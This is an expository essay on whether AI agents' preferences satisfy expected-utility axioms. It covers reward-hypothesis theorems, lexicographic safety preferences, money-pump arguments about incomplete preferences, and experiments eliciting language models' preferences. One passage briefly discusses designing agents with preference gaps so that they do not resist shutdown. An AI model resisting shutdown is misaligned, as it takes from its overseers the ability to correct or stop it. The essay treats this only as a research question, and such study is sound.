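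The slice is convex because the machine can toss a coin to decide which of two policies to follow. It can also produce the same lottery by randomising as it goes, if it remembers what has happened so far. If preferences among random policies satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, they therefore have an expected-utility representation by the mixture-set theorem. But the slice has two dimensions and the tetrahedron has three, so one utility remains free. The first and third descriptions differ in exactly this respect.

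The gap does not close as the run gets longer.

| Apples sorted | Histories | Dimensions of the set of all lotteries | Dimensions the policies cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 15 | 10 |
| 3 | 64 | 63 | 42 |

If every observation is always possible, an agent with *m* possible observations and *k* actions at each step has policies that cover a fraction *m*(*k* − 1)/(*mk* − 1) of the dimensions, regardless of how long the run is. This fraction is about half for an agent with 100 observations and two actions, and 198/199 for an agent with two observations and 100 actions.

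All the missing dimensions concern luck in which observation comes next. At any point in a run, a theorist can raise the utility of every history in which o1 comes next and lower that of every history in which o2 comes next without changing the value of any policy, provided the changes average out to zero at the environment's odds. An agent's policies therefore reveal how it wants to respond to its observations and how it values the odds that its actions bring about, but not how much it would have liked a different observation at the same odds.

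An agent's policies can span a large share of the dimensions and still leave some lotteries far out of reach. If the two observations are equally likely at each of ten steps, no policy can give any single history a probability above 1/1,024. This limits what the agent can bring about much more than it limits what we can infer about its values, because preferences over even a tiny region of lotteries determine values in every direction that the region spans.

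### Deriving rewards from preferences

Reinforcement learning usually relies on a stronger claim than expected utility. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected total of a numerical reward. Bowling and colleagues set out to find exactly which conditions preferences must meet for this to be true.

They start from preferences over all lotteries on finite histories, which they define without reference to any environment. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms then give each history a utility, and the reward for a step can be the utility it adds. But such a reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. For a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action, they add a fifth axiom. Let *t* be one observation and action, and let *t*·*A* be the lottery in which *t* happens first and *A* follows. The axiom states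 that for any lotteries *A* and *B*, and some number γ(*t*) between 0 and 1,

1/(1+γ) · (*t*·*A*) + γ/(1+γ) · *B* ~ 1/(1+γ) · (*t*·*B*) + γ/(1+γ) · *A*.

In terms of utility, putting *t* first multiplies the difference between *A* and *B* by γ(*t*). If γ(*t*) is 1, the agent doesn't mind which of two equally likely futures *t* delays. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a reward *r* such that

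*u*(*t*·*h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) · *u*(*h*),

where *h* is the rest of the history and an empty history has a utility of zero.

Comparing policies cannot directly test the fifth axiom. Bowling and colleagues compare policies after equal numbers of steps, so each policy yields a lottery over histories of one length. The lotteries in the axiom mix histories of different lengths, since *t*·*A* lasts one step longer than *A*. Unless γ(*t*) is zero, no policy in any environment produces them. Policies can test only the axiom's consequences. One consequence is that an agent's ranking of possible futures should not depend on its past. In 2021, David Abel and colleagues described a goal that breaks this rule, in which an agent with two actions must take a different one in each of two places. Whichever action the agent takes in one place, it then prefers the other action in the other place.

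The reward is also less precisely determined if we know only how the agent ranks its policies. In the theorem, *r* is unique except for its scale. But suppose the sorting machine sorts a long series of apples, its actions don't affect which ones arrive, and γ is constant. Adding 100 to the reward for every ripe apple, whether the machine packs or composts it, doesn't change its ranking of policies.

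Another of Abel's goals is to prefer one of two policies that differ only in what they would do in a place neither ever reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude this goal by assuming that an agent is indifferent between policies that produce the same lotteries over histories. Their agent therefore has no preferences about how it would act in situations that never arise, even though it must have preferences about lotteries that no policy can produce.

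An agent that can rank every lottery may still be unable to rank every policy. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if its lottery is at least as good at every step after some point. Suppose one policy's total reward alternates between 1 and 0 forever, while another's stays at 1/2. Each policy is repeatedly worse than the other, so the agent can't rank them.

Bowling and colleagues want goals to be specified before any particular environment, so that the agent has to find out how to achieve them. This gives a designer a reason to rank lotteries that no policy produces in the current environment, but it is not evidence that an existing agent ranks them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that accepting the reward hypothesis excludes goals with parts an agent cannot compare. An agent that ranked only its own policies would have fewer comparisons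 to make.

Environments play a slightly larger part in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022), which describes a process where each action leads from one state of the world to another with some probability. Preferences must cover all lotteries over the finite histories that are possible in this process. But the process only determines which histories are possible, and its probabilities play no role in the theorems.

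Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that if preferences among futures don't depend on the past, each step has a reward and a positive number that multiplies the utility of everything after it. A stronger axiom, *additivity*, makes all the multipliers equal to 1, so a history's utility is the sum of its rewards. Additivity also lets them extend preferences from a smaller domain. If we know how the agent ranks all lotteries over histories that begin in one state, we can work out its preferences about histories that begin in any state reachable from there, because the utility of the later part of a history is the utility of the whole minus that of the earlier part.

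This extension still requires all the lotteries that begin in the first state, including those no policy can produce. Suppose an action leads to either of two places with equal probability. Each policy has the same expected total whether arriving at either place is worth 1, or arriving at one is worth 2 and at the other 0. Preferences among policies depend only on the average of the two rewards, so subtraction cannot recover them individually.

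### Optimal policies without rewards

Someone who only wants to know which policy is best needs fewer assumptions. In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) study agents that learn from people's preferences over finite runs. They call a policy optimal if no other policy does better from any history that could occur. Their main condition, *consistency*, is that if *B* is at least as good as *A*, replacing *A* with *B* in a lottery never makes the lottery worse. The independence axiom also requires the converse.

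They prove that a deterministic optimal policy exists if the agent's preferences are complete, transitive and consistent over all lotteries on attainable histories. The agent can find such a policy by working backwards from the last step, choosing the best action at each point.

Limiting the domain to attainable histories excludes none of the sorting machine's four histories, so the theorem covers the whole tetrahedron. The proof, however, uses only comparisons between lotteries that two policies would produce from the same point in a run. The conclusion would therefore still hold if the agent made only those comparisons, as long as its later choices were consistent with its earlier ones. After seeing a ripe apple, the sorting machine would need to rank packing it against composting it, and likewise for an unripe apple. Its ranking of policies at the start would need to agree with these later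 rankings. It would not need to compare a packed ripe apple with a composted unripe one.

Without consistency, completeness and transitivity don't guarantee that one policy is best at every point in a run. In a counterexample from Colaço Carr and colleagues, an action is good if the run is sure to begin in a particular way, and bad otherwise. At the start, chance determines how the run will begin, so the best plan is never to take the action. If the run then begins that way, the best plan from then on is to take the action at the next opportunity. No policy is best at both times. An updateless agent would still have a best policy, since it chooses only at the start.

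Optimal policies can also exist when no reward function fits the agent's preferences. One example is an agent that treats some event as an unacceptable risk. Suppose a delivery robot ranks lotteries with no risk of hitting a pedestrian by their expected number of on-time deliveries. It ranks any lottery with such a risk below all the safe ones, and compares risky lotteries only by how small the risk is. The robot prefers being on time to being late if both are safe, but is indifferent between them if both carry the same 1% risk. These preferences violate independence but satisfy consistency, so the robot has an optimal policy.

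An agent's memory also limits its policies. A sorting machine that cannot see whether an apple is ripe has only the policies xx and yy. Neither is optimal in the sense of Colaço Carr and colleagues, because packing is best for ripe apples and composting is best for unripe ones. They prove that a limited agent has an optimal policy exactly when some action is best in all the attainable situations the agent cannot tell apart at a given step.

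### Putting safety before reward

The robot with the unacceptable risk ignores punctuality once some risk is unavoidable. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) describes agents that put safety first without doing this. Their preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence but not continuity. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that such preferences can be represented by a list of utilities instead of a single number. The agent compares expected values *lexicographically*, so the second utility matters only if the first is tied, and so on.

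Shakerinava and colleagues extend this theorem to series of events, again assuming preferences over every lottery. If preferences among futures do not depend on the past, each event has a list of rewards and a matrix that adjusts the value of what follows. If one outcome is infinitely bad, so that any lottery that might result in it is worse than every safe lottery, two numbers are enough. In one of their examples, the agent gives up a high reward to take a safer path but pursues reward when two paths are equally safe.

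If an agent that puts safety first has only finitely many options, an observer can't distinguish it from an ordinary maximiser with a large penalty for harm, because some penalty is large enough to produce the same ranking. However, no single penalty is large enough for every finite list of options. Suppose a maximising robot values an on-time delivery at 1, a late one at 0, and hitting a pedestrian at −2,000. A quick route is on time unless the robot hits someone. If the risk of a collision is 1 in 1,000, the quick route is worth 0.999 − 2 = −1.001, so the robot takes a safe but slow route worth 0. If the risk falls to 1 in 10,000, the quick route is worth 0.9999 − 0.2 = 0.7999, and the robot takes it. A robot that puts safety first would still take the slow route.

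Random policies can reveal the difference between an ordinary maximiser and a robot that puts safety first. If there is also a route that is both quick and safe, a random policy can usually take that route but have a tiny chance of taking the dangerous one. An ordinary maximiser prefers this policy to the slow route if the chance is small enough, while a robot that puts safety first prefers the slow route. Both would choose the quick, safe route if they could, so they have the same best policy even though their rankings differ.

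The full domain matters more to the designer, who doesn't know how small the risks will be. A lexicographic rule needs no new penalty for each environment. But if every action carries some risk, exact ties will be rare, and the robot will choose almost entirely by risk, however small the difference in risk and however large the reward.

### Agents with limited memory

In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) start from the agent's options. They compare 17 ways of specifying an objective by asking which rankings of policies each can produce in each environment. Their policies are *stationary*, meaning that the probabilities of the agent's actions depend only on the current state of the world.

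Subramani and colleagues find no way of specifying tasks that is both more expressive than the rest and easy to optimise with current methods. Five of the methods they study can each express a task that the others cannot. One uses a long-run average of rewards, and another applies a nonlinear function to total reward. A third, the reward machine, tracks what has happened so that rewards can depend on it. A fourth uses a formula of temporal logic, such as "eventually deliver the parcel", and scores a policy by the probability that the formula comes true. The fifth adds a term that depends on how random the agent's choices are. The expected total of ordinary rewards is therefore one of several ways to rank the same options.

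The set of lotteries that stationary policies produce need not be convex. Suppose an agent acts twice, sees the same thing both times, and each time does x with probability *p* and otherwise does y. It can be certain to do x twice or certain to do y twice, but it cannot give each of these a probability of 1/2, because it would have to remember its first action. As *p* varies, the lotteries trace a curve, and no lottery on the curve is a mixture of two others on it.

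The independence axiom then has nothing to apply to, since it concerns mixtures. Yet expected utility still constrains the agent.

| Probability of x each time | x twice | one of each | y twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 |
| 1/3 | 1/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the agent prefers *p* = 1 to *p* = 0 but prefers *p* = 1/3 to *p* = 2/3. The first preference gives the differences (1, 0, −1) and the second gives (−1/3, 0, 1/3). Adding three times the second to the first gives zero, so the two preferences fail the test for coherent extendibility. (Splitting "one of each" by order doesn't remove the conflict, because both orders are equally likely.) Checking von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms on the agent's options alone would miss this conflict, which checking for an extension would find.

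### Randomness from chance and from choice

Reinforcement learning systems often randomise deliberately. Under a *Boltzmann policy*, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β*Q*), where *Q* is the action's value and β determines how strongly the agent favours higher-valued actions. Many systems also receive a bonus for randomness. This conflicts with independence, which makes a random choice worth exactly the probability-weighted average of the options it mixes.

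*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) removes the conflict by applying von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms only to lotteries over pairs of a starting state and a deterministic policy. The environment or some other outside process supplies all the randomness. This domain still includes comparisons between starting states, even though no policy offers a choice between them, and it leaves open the value of a policy that randomises for itself.

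Pitis fills the gap with further axioms. One requires that the relative probability of two actions depend only on the difference in their values, and not on what else is available. Another requires that the probability of an action depend only on how much the agent would lose if that action disappeared. With at least three actions, and some conditions on how values behave over time and when actions improve, the agent must follow a Boltzmann policy and value a set of actions at

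(1/β) · log Σ exp(β*Q*).

Suppose three routes are each worth 1/2 and β is 1. Choosing among them is worth 1/2 + log 3, or about 1.6, while having a die assign one of them is worth 1/2. The two situations can produce identical lotteries over histories. Bowling and colleagues would have to call them equally good, whereas Pitis argues that an agent that makes its own choice keeps the ability to change course. That ability is a reason to value choice if the model leaves out something the agent might learn. But if a policy specifies a response to every possible observation, its value already includes the benefit of responding, and the log 3 bonus counts that benefit again.

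The bonus also depends on how the theorist divides up the options. Pitis describes a language model choosing among 11 equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. A Boltzmann policy gives the paraphrases a combined probability of about 91%. At β = 1, the bonus is log 11, or about 2.4, compared with about 0.7 if the ten paraphrases counted as one reply. Pitis suggests grouping similar actions. Otherwise, adding labels can make an agent's option set more valuable even though the agent can bring about nothing new that it cares about.

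## Whether the missing options will ever be offered

An agent's option set can grow even if the agent doesn't change. A stranger can propose a trade, developers can train the agent in a new setting, and an engineer can give it a new tool. If the missing options are likely to arrive in one of these ways, the agent has a practical reason to have coherent preferences about them beforehand.

### The exploitation argument

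The usual argument for this relies on money pumps. Suppose the delivery robot is carrying a cake and has ten units of battery charge. It prefers carrying flowers to a cake, books to flowers, and a cake to books, and it will give up a unit of charge for each improvement. A dispatcher offers to swap the cake for flowers, then the flowers for books, then the books for the cake, and takes one unit each time. The robot accepts every offer and ends up with the same cake and seven units of charge.

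The dispatcher must be able to offer all three swaps and charge for them. The robot must be able to hold flowers and nine units, then books and eight, then the cake and seven, and it must prefer each of these to the one before. If the dispatcher has no flowers, the robot keeps its cake and loses nothing, although its preferences are still cyclic.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines an argument that builds on cases like this. The first premise is that any agent that violates one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms is exploitable. The second is that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human-level cognitive skills, will not be exploitable, because developers will work so hard to make it competent. Such a system would therefore satisfy all the axioms and behave as if it maximised expected utility. Stephen Omohundro sketched the argument in 2008,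 and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it. Bales rejects both premises, though he thinks weaker versions of the argument may survive.

### A pump for incomplete preferences

Suppose the robot can take books to a school (A) or medicine to a patient (B), and has no preference between the two. A+ is the school job with one extra unit of charge. The robot prefers A+ to A, but has no preference between A+ and B either. So it has a preference gap between A and B, rather than being indifferent. If it were indifferent between them, it would prefer A+ to B.

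The robot starts with A+. Someone offers to swap A+ for B, and then B for A. Neither swap goes against the robot's preferences, so it may accept both. It then has A when it could have kept A+. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a pump of this kind in 1997.

This pump works only if the robot starts with A+ and can swap A+ for B and then B for A. It also requires that the trade from A back to A+ be missing. If the robot could make that trade for free, for instance at a free charging point, the loss would not last. Even when all these conditions hold, the robot's preferences don't force it to accept the swaps. If it tosses a fair coin over each offer, it ends up with A only one time in four. The robot with the cake, by contrast, prefers to accept every swap.

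The robot could protect itself by refusing any swap unless it prefers what it would get. But suppose it starts with A, and someone offers to swap A for B and then B for A+. Under this policy, the robot refuses the first swap and never reaches A+. This happens only if no one offers to swap A directly for A+, because the robot would accept that swap at once.

### Remembering what the agent turned down

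Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI, replies that an agent with gaps can follow a simple policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. When the robot swaps A+ for B, it turns down A+, so it must then refuse A, which is worse than A+, and keep B.

Thornley argues that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down X to reach a choice between Y and Z. The policy could go against the agent's preferences only by forbidding Y, because Y is worse than X, when the agent prefers Y to Z. But then Z would be worse than X too, and the agent would not have turned down X to choose between two worse options.

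An agent with cyclic preferences can't protect itself so easily. The robot with the cake can stop after one or two swaps, but only by refusing a swap it would prefer to accept.

The policy depends only on the past, so it blocks Chang's pump even if the second offer comes as a surprise. But a robot without foresight can end up with no permitted option. This happens if it swaps A+ for B and the patient then cancels, leaving only job A, which the policy forbids. Foresight also matters when the robot has to give up A for B to reach A+. It then has to compare whole plans and reject keeping A because another plan leads to A+.

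*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* calls an agent *unexploitable* if its preferences can't force it into a sure loss, and *opportunistic* if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. To achieve both, the post proposes a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality, under which the agent picks an available plan that it finds acceptable at the time.

Bales suspects that the pump against gaps still works if we only want to model how an agent behaves, not how it reaches its decisions. A robot that swaps A+ for B and then refuses A behaves just like one that prefers B to both. Thornley answers that the two robots would behave differently when offered other choices. Suppose an agent swaps A for B, swaps B back for A, and then refuses to swap A for B+, an improved version of B. If its preferences were complete, the first two swaps would show that it values A and B equally, so it should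 have accepted B+. An observer can detect the gap this way only if somebody offers B+.

### Whether gaps close by themselves

Thornley hopes incomplete preferences will help designers build agents that don't resist shutdown. The forum post *Why Not Subagents?* argues that agents will tend to fill the gaps in their preferences, which would defeat this plan. One of its authors had earlier defended the opposite view.

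In the post's main example, David and John have to share a pizza, and either can veto a change of topping. These are the utilities for three of the toppings.

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. As a pair, they have no preference between anchovy and either of the other toppings.

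Suppose that on one evening in five they have mushroom and can change to anchovy, and on the other four they have anchovy and can change to pepperoni. If they use their vetoes, they eat mushroom 20% of the time and anchovy 80%. They could instead agree in advance that John will give up his veto and that David will draw lots and give up his with probability 1/4. They can then expect to eat anchovy 80% of the time (20% + 60%), as before, and pepperoni the other 20%. Pepperoni has replaced mushroom, so each of them gains 0.2 on average. David needs the lottery because if he gave up his veto for certain, his average would fall from 2.6 to 2.2.

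The bargain depends on which trades come up. If they never get the chance to trade mushroom for anchovy, David gains nothing by giving up his veto, and the gap leaves them no worse off.

The post acknowledges that David and John, in its example, plan ahead when they make the agreement but not when they trade. It suggests that a designer or a training process could plan on behalf of an agent that doesn't. Thornley replies that neither kind of agent has a reason to change its preferences, because an agent that plans can already avoid the loss and one that doesn't plan won't notice it. Designers who want the gaps could leave them in.

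*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that agents will fill the gaps in their own preferences. It takes as given that no known technology lets an AI agent change its objectives as people change their desires. An agent can toss a coin when it has no preference, but it still has no preference afterwards. Developers could still fill these gaps for agents.

Gaps can cause another problem, which also depends on how much there is to rank. Suppose a robot uses two utility functions and prefers one lottery to another only if its expected value is higher on both. A sure result scores 1 on each function. A coin toss gives either a result that scores 4 and 0 or one that scores 0 and 4, so it averages 2 on each. The robot prefers the toss to the sure result, yet it prefers neither of the toss's possible results to the sure one. This violates *negative dominance*, the principle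 that an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second.

*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that agents with incomplete preferences over a sufficiently rich domain can't satisfy both negative dominance and independence, and presents this as a reason to look for a theory without independence. The conflict doesn't arise if the robot's lotteries involve only two of these three results.

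### The axiom without a pump

Bales's main objection to the exploitation argument is that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The nearest thing to one involves an agent like the robot that puts safety first. Let A be delivery on time, B delivery late, and C hitting a pedestrian. The robot would rather be late than accept any risk of C. Let A− be delivery on time with one unit less charge, which the robot still prefers to being late. It therefore prefers A− to any lottery that gives A with some risk of C. This means it will give up one unit of charge to remove the risk, whether that risk is one in ten or one in a billion.

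The robot gets a lower risk in return for its payment, so the payment isn't a sure loss, though it may look extravagant. Bales calls this *quasi-exploitation* and doubts that advanced AI would always avoid it. A system that assigned infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people would also pay a fixed price to remove any chance of it, however small.

The argument assumes that whenever one outcome is better than another, a third lies strictly between them. Applying this repeatedly gives an endless series of ever finer outcomes. Bales notes that someone might deny that a finite system can display this "infinite richness". The original delivery robot has no outcome between "on time" and "late", so nobody could exploit it in this way. A robot that counts whole units of battery charge has some outcomes in between, but they soon run out. Bales adds that even if the assumption is granted,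 a sure loss doesn't follow.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who wrote a book on money pumps, gives money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity, but Thornley points out that he assumes complete preferences in them. The arguments therefore don't apply to an agent that has preference gaps and can defend those gaps with Thornley's policy.

### Whether anyone will exploit the agent

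An agent can be exploitable without anyone ever exploiting it. In the forum discussion *Why Universal Comparability of Utility?*, someone asks why an agent should be able to compare a world where the only food is peach ice cream with a world where Shakespeare never existed.

One commenter imagines an adversary, Dr Malicious, who has an incentive to push an AI towards possible worlds over which its preferences aren't ordered and use a money pump on it there, but who would have no reason to try if its preferences were ordered everywhere. The reply is that nobody really risks being exploited this way, so the gaps in the AI's preferences aren't a problem.

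The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The commenter who invented Dr Malicious agrees that gaps matter only if someone might try to exploit them and could create the situation needed to do so. Anyone who could abolish all other food would have easier ways to make money. The commenter thinks people do lose money this way on Wall Street, where exploiting them is cheap, and in Las Vegas, where many people make the same mistakes. Elsewhere it is rarely worth the effort, since victims soon notice.

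Bales also sees no benefit in protection against purely hypothetical exploitation. To exploit an AI's preferences about a rare mineral, an adversary would have to know about them, want to take advantage of them, and have some of the mineral. An adversary could also use lies, threats or better knowledge of the stock market, which work even on agents that satisfy every axiom. Bales points out that many company boards decide by majority vote, even though three members with transitive preferences can vote for X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Boards face fierce competition, so if this made them easy to exploit, one would expect fewer of them to use majority voting.

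Protection also has drawbacks. Developers could instead spend that effort teaching an AI about finance. Computing the best act becomes intractable if the AI distinguishes enough states, although an approximation may be feasible. If an AI with cyclic preferences designs a successor with transitive ones, the successor will sometimes pay for things its designer considers worse. Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full protection probably outweigh the benefits.

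Bales's argument is more reassuring for some agents than for others. Suppose a money pump costs £1,000 to discover and earns a penny each time it works. It has to work 100,000 times to recover that cost, which is unrealistic with one delivery robot but might be feasible with a software agent that trades online in a million copies, all with the same preferences. Bales leaves open whether access to an AI's source code would make exploitation easier.

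Adversaries can exploit an agent only with trades they can supply. A swindler can offer a robot a new contract on the weather, but nobody can offer it a coin toss that determines the weather. The threat of exploitation may therefore justify preferences about many options an agent currently lacks, but it can't justify ranking the impossible acts in Savage's full domain.

### What training covers

Yudkowsky also argues, without assuming an adversary, that almost any training environment that grades later outcomes will penalise strategies that go round in circles. He thinks natural selection has penalised such strategies in living things too. If developers reward the delivery robot for parcels delivered, each lap of the town takes up time it could have spent delivering, which reduces its reward. This argument relies on what training rewards as well as on the axioms, so it avoids Shah's argument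 that some utility function fits any behaviour.

Training can only penalise circles that the agent has a chance to complete. It may teach the robot not to drive round the block, but it cannot directly correct a circle in the robot's preferences about cakes, flowers and books if no dispatcher ever offers to swap its load.

Training can also leave out some of the odds that an agent will face later. Suppose an on-time delivery earns 1, a late one 0.5 and a damaged one 0, and the chance of rain during training is always between 10% and 30%. The park path is then worth between 0.7 and 0.9, the arcade 0.5 and the cycle lane between 0.1 and 0.3. A robot that calculates expected rewards always takes the park path, and so does a robot that has simply learned to take it, so both earn the same reward every day. If the chance of rain later rises to 60%, the three routes are worth 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, so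 the calculating robot switches to the cycle lane while the other still takes the park path.

Bales accepts a limited version of Yudkowsky's point, that AI systems may come to approximate expected utility maximisers in the situations they are most likely to meet, especially those that resemble their training. Developers could extend this to more situations by including swindlers in the training environment, but the swindlers would test only the trades that the developers had thought of.

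Bales also concludes that knowing an AI maximises expected utility helps only if we can limit which utilities and probabilities it might have. Otherwise a utility function can fit even the behaviour of the robot that bought back its own cake, by treating a cake in the afternoon as a different outcome from a cake in the morning. Bales suggests that the limits could come from studying current training methods, or from an argument that successful agents tend to have simple utility functions. He thinks what we learn about an AI's goals this way may matter more than the expected utility model itself, though he would keep the model as one of several.

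### Giving an agent new tools

A new tool can give an agent options that nobody traded or trained for. One commenter in *Why Universal Comparability of Utility?* sees this as a reason to want an agent that can decide in every situation, so that even new physics won't cause undefined behaviour. But someone who knows all of an agent's preferences among its old options may not be able to predict what it will do with a new one.

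Karni and Vierø (2013) offer a partial answer in *Reverse Bayesianism*. They build states as in the example of the two buttons, so that each state specifies what every available act would lead to. Suppose an AI purchasing agent can order from two suppliers, North and South, and each may deliver on time or late. That makes four states. When the agent gains access to a third supplier, East, each state splits in two, because it must now also specify whether East would deliver on time.

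If *s* and *t* are old states and *E*(*s*) and *E*(*t*) are the pairs of new states they split into, the rule is

*P*(*s*) / *P*(*t*) = *P*′(*E*(*s*)) / *P*′(*E*(*t*)),

where *P* gives the probabilities before the discovery and *P*′ those after it. Since the pairs together cover every possibility, each pair must have the same total probability as the state it came from. The table gives two ways to follow the rule.

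| Who would be on time | Old probability | First agent: East on time / late | Second agent: East on time / late |
|---|---|---|---|
| North and South | 0.4 | 0.30 / 0.10 | 0.20 / 0.20 |
| North only | 0.3 | 0.25 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.20 |
| South only | 0.2 | 0.15 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.15 |
| neither | 0.1 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.05 |

Both agents still give North a 0.7 chance of being on time and South a 0.6 chance, so they prefer North to South. But the first agent gives East a 0.75 chance and will switch to it, while the second gives East a 0.4 chance and will stay with North. The rule doesn't favour either agent.

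A new outcome changes the probabilities in a different way. Suppose the agent has only North and South but discovers that goods can arrive broken. There are now nine states, five of which involve breakage. If the agent gives those five a total probability of 0.2, the probabilities of the four original states shrink in proportion, from 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.32, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08. This is the reverse of Bayes' rule, which raises the probabilities of the remaining states in proportion when evidence rules some out. Karni and Vierø's theory doesn't determine the 0.2, or how bad it is to receive broken goods.

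They apply the same rule when an agent learns that something it had considered impossible can happen. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, not knowing that mosquitoes bred in the water and carried yellow fever. Someone who learned this would have to assign some probability to states that had none before, taking it proportionally from the others.

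The rule assumes that a discovery doesn't change how the agent ranks lotteries over familiar outcomes or bets on the old states. It also assumes that the agent has complete preferences over all conceivable acts at every stage. Karni and Vierø therefore keep the full domain and enlarge it after each discovery.

A discovery can also be evidence about the old options. If East entered the market because North was struggling, the agent should lower its confidence in North relative to South, and some of the old ratios will change. In a later paper, Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow the discovery of a new outcome to rule out states that the agent had considered possible. If developers retrain an AI agent to use a new tool, the training itself might change the agent's attitude to risk or its beliefs about the old suppliers.

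Karni and Vierø's theory doesn't dictate the probabilities of new events. They argue that this isn't a serious limitation, because Savage's theory doesn't dictate an agent's starting probabilities either. In both theories, the probabilities come from the agent's preferences. In a follow-up paper, they quote the economist Kelvin Lancaster, who complained in 1966 that a consumer's preferences among existing goods reveal nothing about how the consumer will rank goods once a new one appears. Karni and Vierø's rule, by comparison, does preserve the agent's attitude to risk and the relative probabilities of the old events.

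An agent may also expect discoveries that it can't yet describe. Karni and Vierø (2016) model agents that assign a probability to finding unknown outcomes and a utility to whatever those turn out to be. This could help the purchasing agent decide whether to look for new suppliers, but an observer couldn't use it to predict which supplier the agent will choose once East appears. Even with a record of every order the agent has placed with North and South, the observer would have to give the agent access to East and watch what it chooses, or ask it how likely East is to deliver on time.

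## What language models' answers about hypothetical outcomes add

If the purchasing agent runs on a language model, an observer can ask it whether it would order from East. Language models can compare outcomes they cannot bring about, such as a fall in world poverty and an asteroid impact. Their answers might therefore provide comparisons that an observer could not get from their choices.

An extension of a ranking has to agree with the original, so the answers must match the agent's choices wherever an observer can see both. Suppose the delivery robot's choices rank the park path above the arcade and the arcade above the cycle lane. If the robot says it prefers the arcade to the park path, its answers don't extend its preferences, even if they are sensible about the other six conceivable acts. A match would be only weak evidence that the answers extend its preferences, since a random ranking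 of all nine acts puts the three routes in the right order one time in six.

### Utilities from forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models such questions. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, including "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "You become a fry cook at McDonald's". They presented two outcomes at a time as options A and B and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question ten times in each order and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

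The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs. In the version of the paper for the 2025 NeurIPS conference, Mazeika and colleagues used 8,965 of these to estimate utilities, favouring pairs whose outcomes seemed close in value and had appeared in few comparisons so far. Since a model doesn't always give the same answer twice, they treated an outcome's utility as a random quantity with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

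*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( [μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. If the means differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time. This is a *Thurstonian* model, after the psychologist Louis Thurstone.

| Measure | Random answers | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence: how often the model gives its more common answer to a pair | 58.7% | 90.3% |
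| Accuracy: how often the fitted utilities predict the more common answer for pairs left out of the fitting | 50.3% | 92.0% |

(Random answers score above 50% on confidence because 20 coin tosses rarely split evenly.)

Both measures rose with the models' general ability, which Mazeika and colleagues estimated from scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The correlation between MMLU score and accuracy was 0.76. Preference cycles among three outcomes became rarer, and their probability fell below 1% in the largest models, though GPT-4o's reported log probability was −1.61, which would be about 2.5% in base 10. These are older models, with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B among the strongest, but later work has found similar consistency in newer ones.

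An accuracy of 92% is good evidence that GPT-4o's answers follow an ordering of the list. It isn't evidence that GPT-4o maximises expected utility, because accuracy depends only on which outcome the model chose more often, and ordinal utilities can predict that.

### From an ordering to expected utility

The distances between the fitted utilities come from how often the model changes its answer. They need not match von Neumann and Morgenstern's distances, which come from the odds at which an agent is indifferent between a lottery and a sure outcome.

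Suppose a language model chooses "late" over "damaged" 84% of the time, and "on time" over "late" 84% of the time. If every utility has a variance of 1/2, the fitted utilities are 0 for "damaged", 1 for "late" and 2 for "on time". A lottery with even chances of "on time" and "damaged" has an expected utility of 1, so the model should choose it over "late" half the time. If the model chooses "late" over the lottery 84% of the time, the lottery's fitted utility is 0, which is 1 less than its expected utility. If the model never changed its answers, its choices between outcomes would not determine the distances between their utilities, and only choices involving lotteries could.

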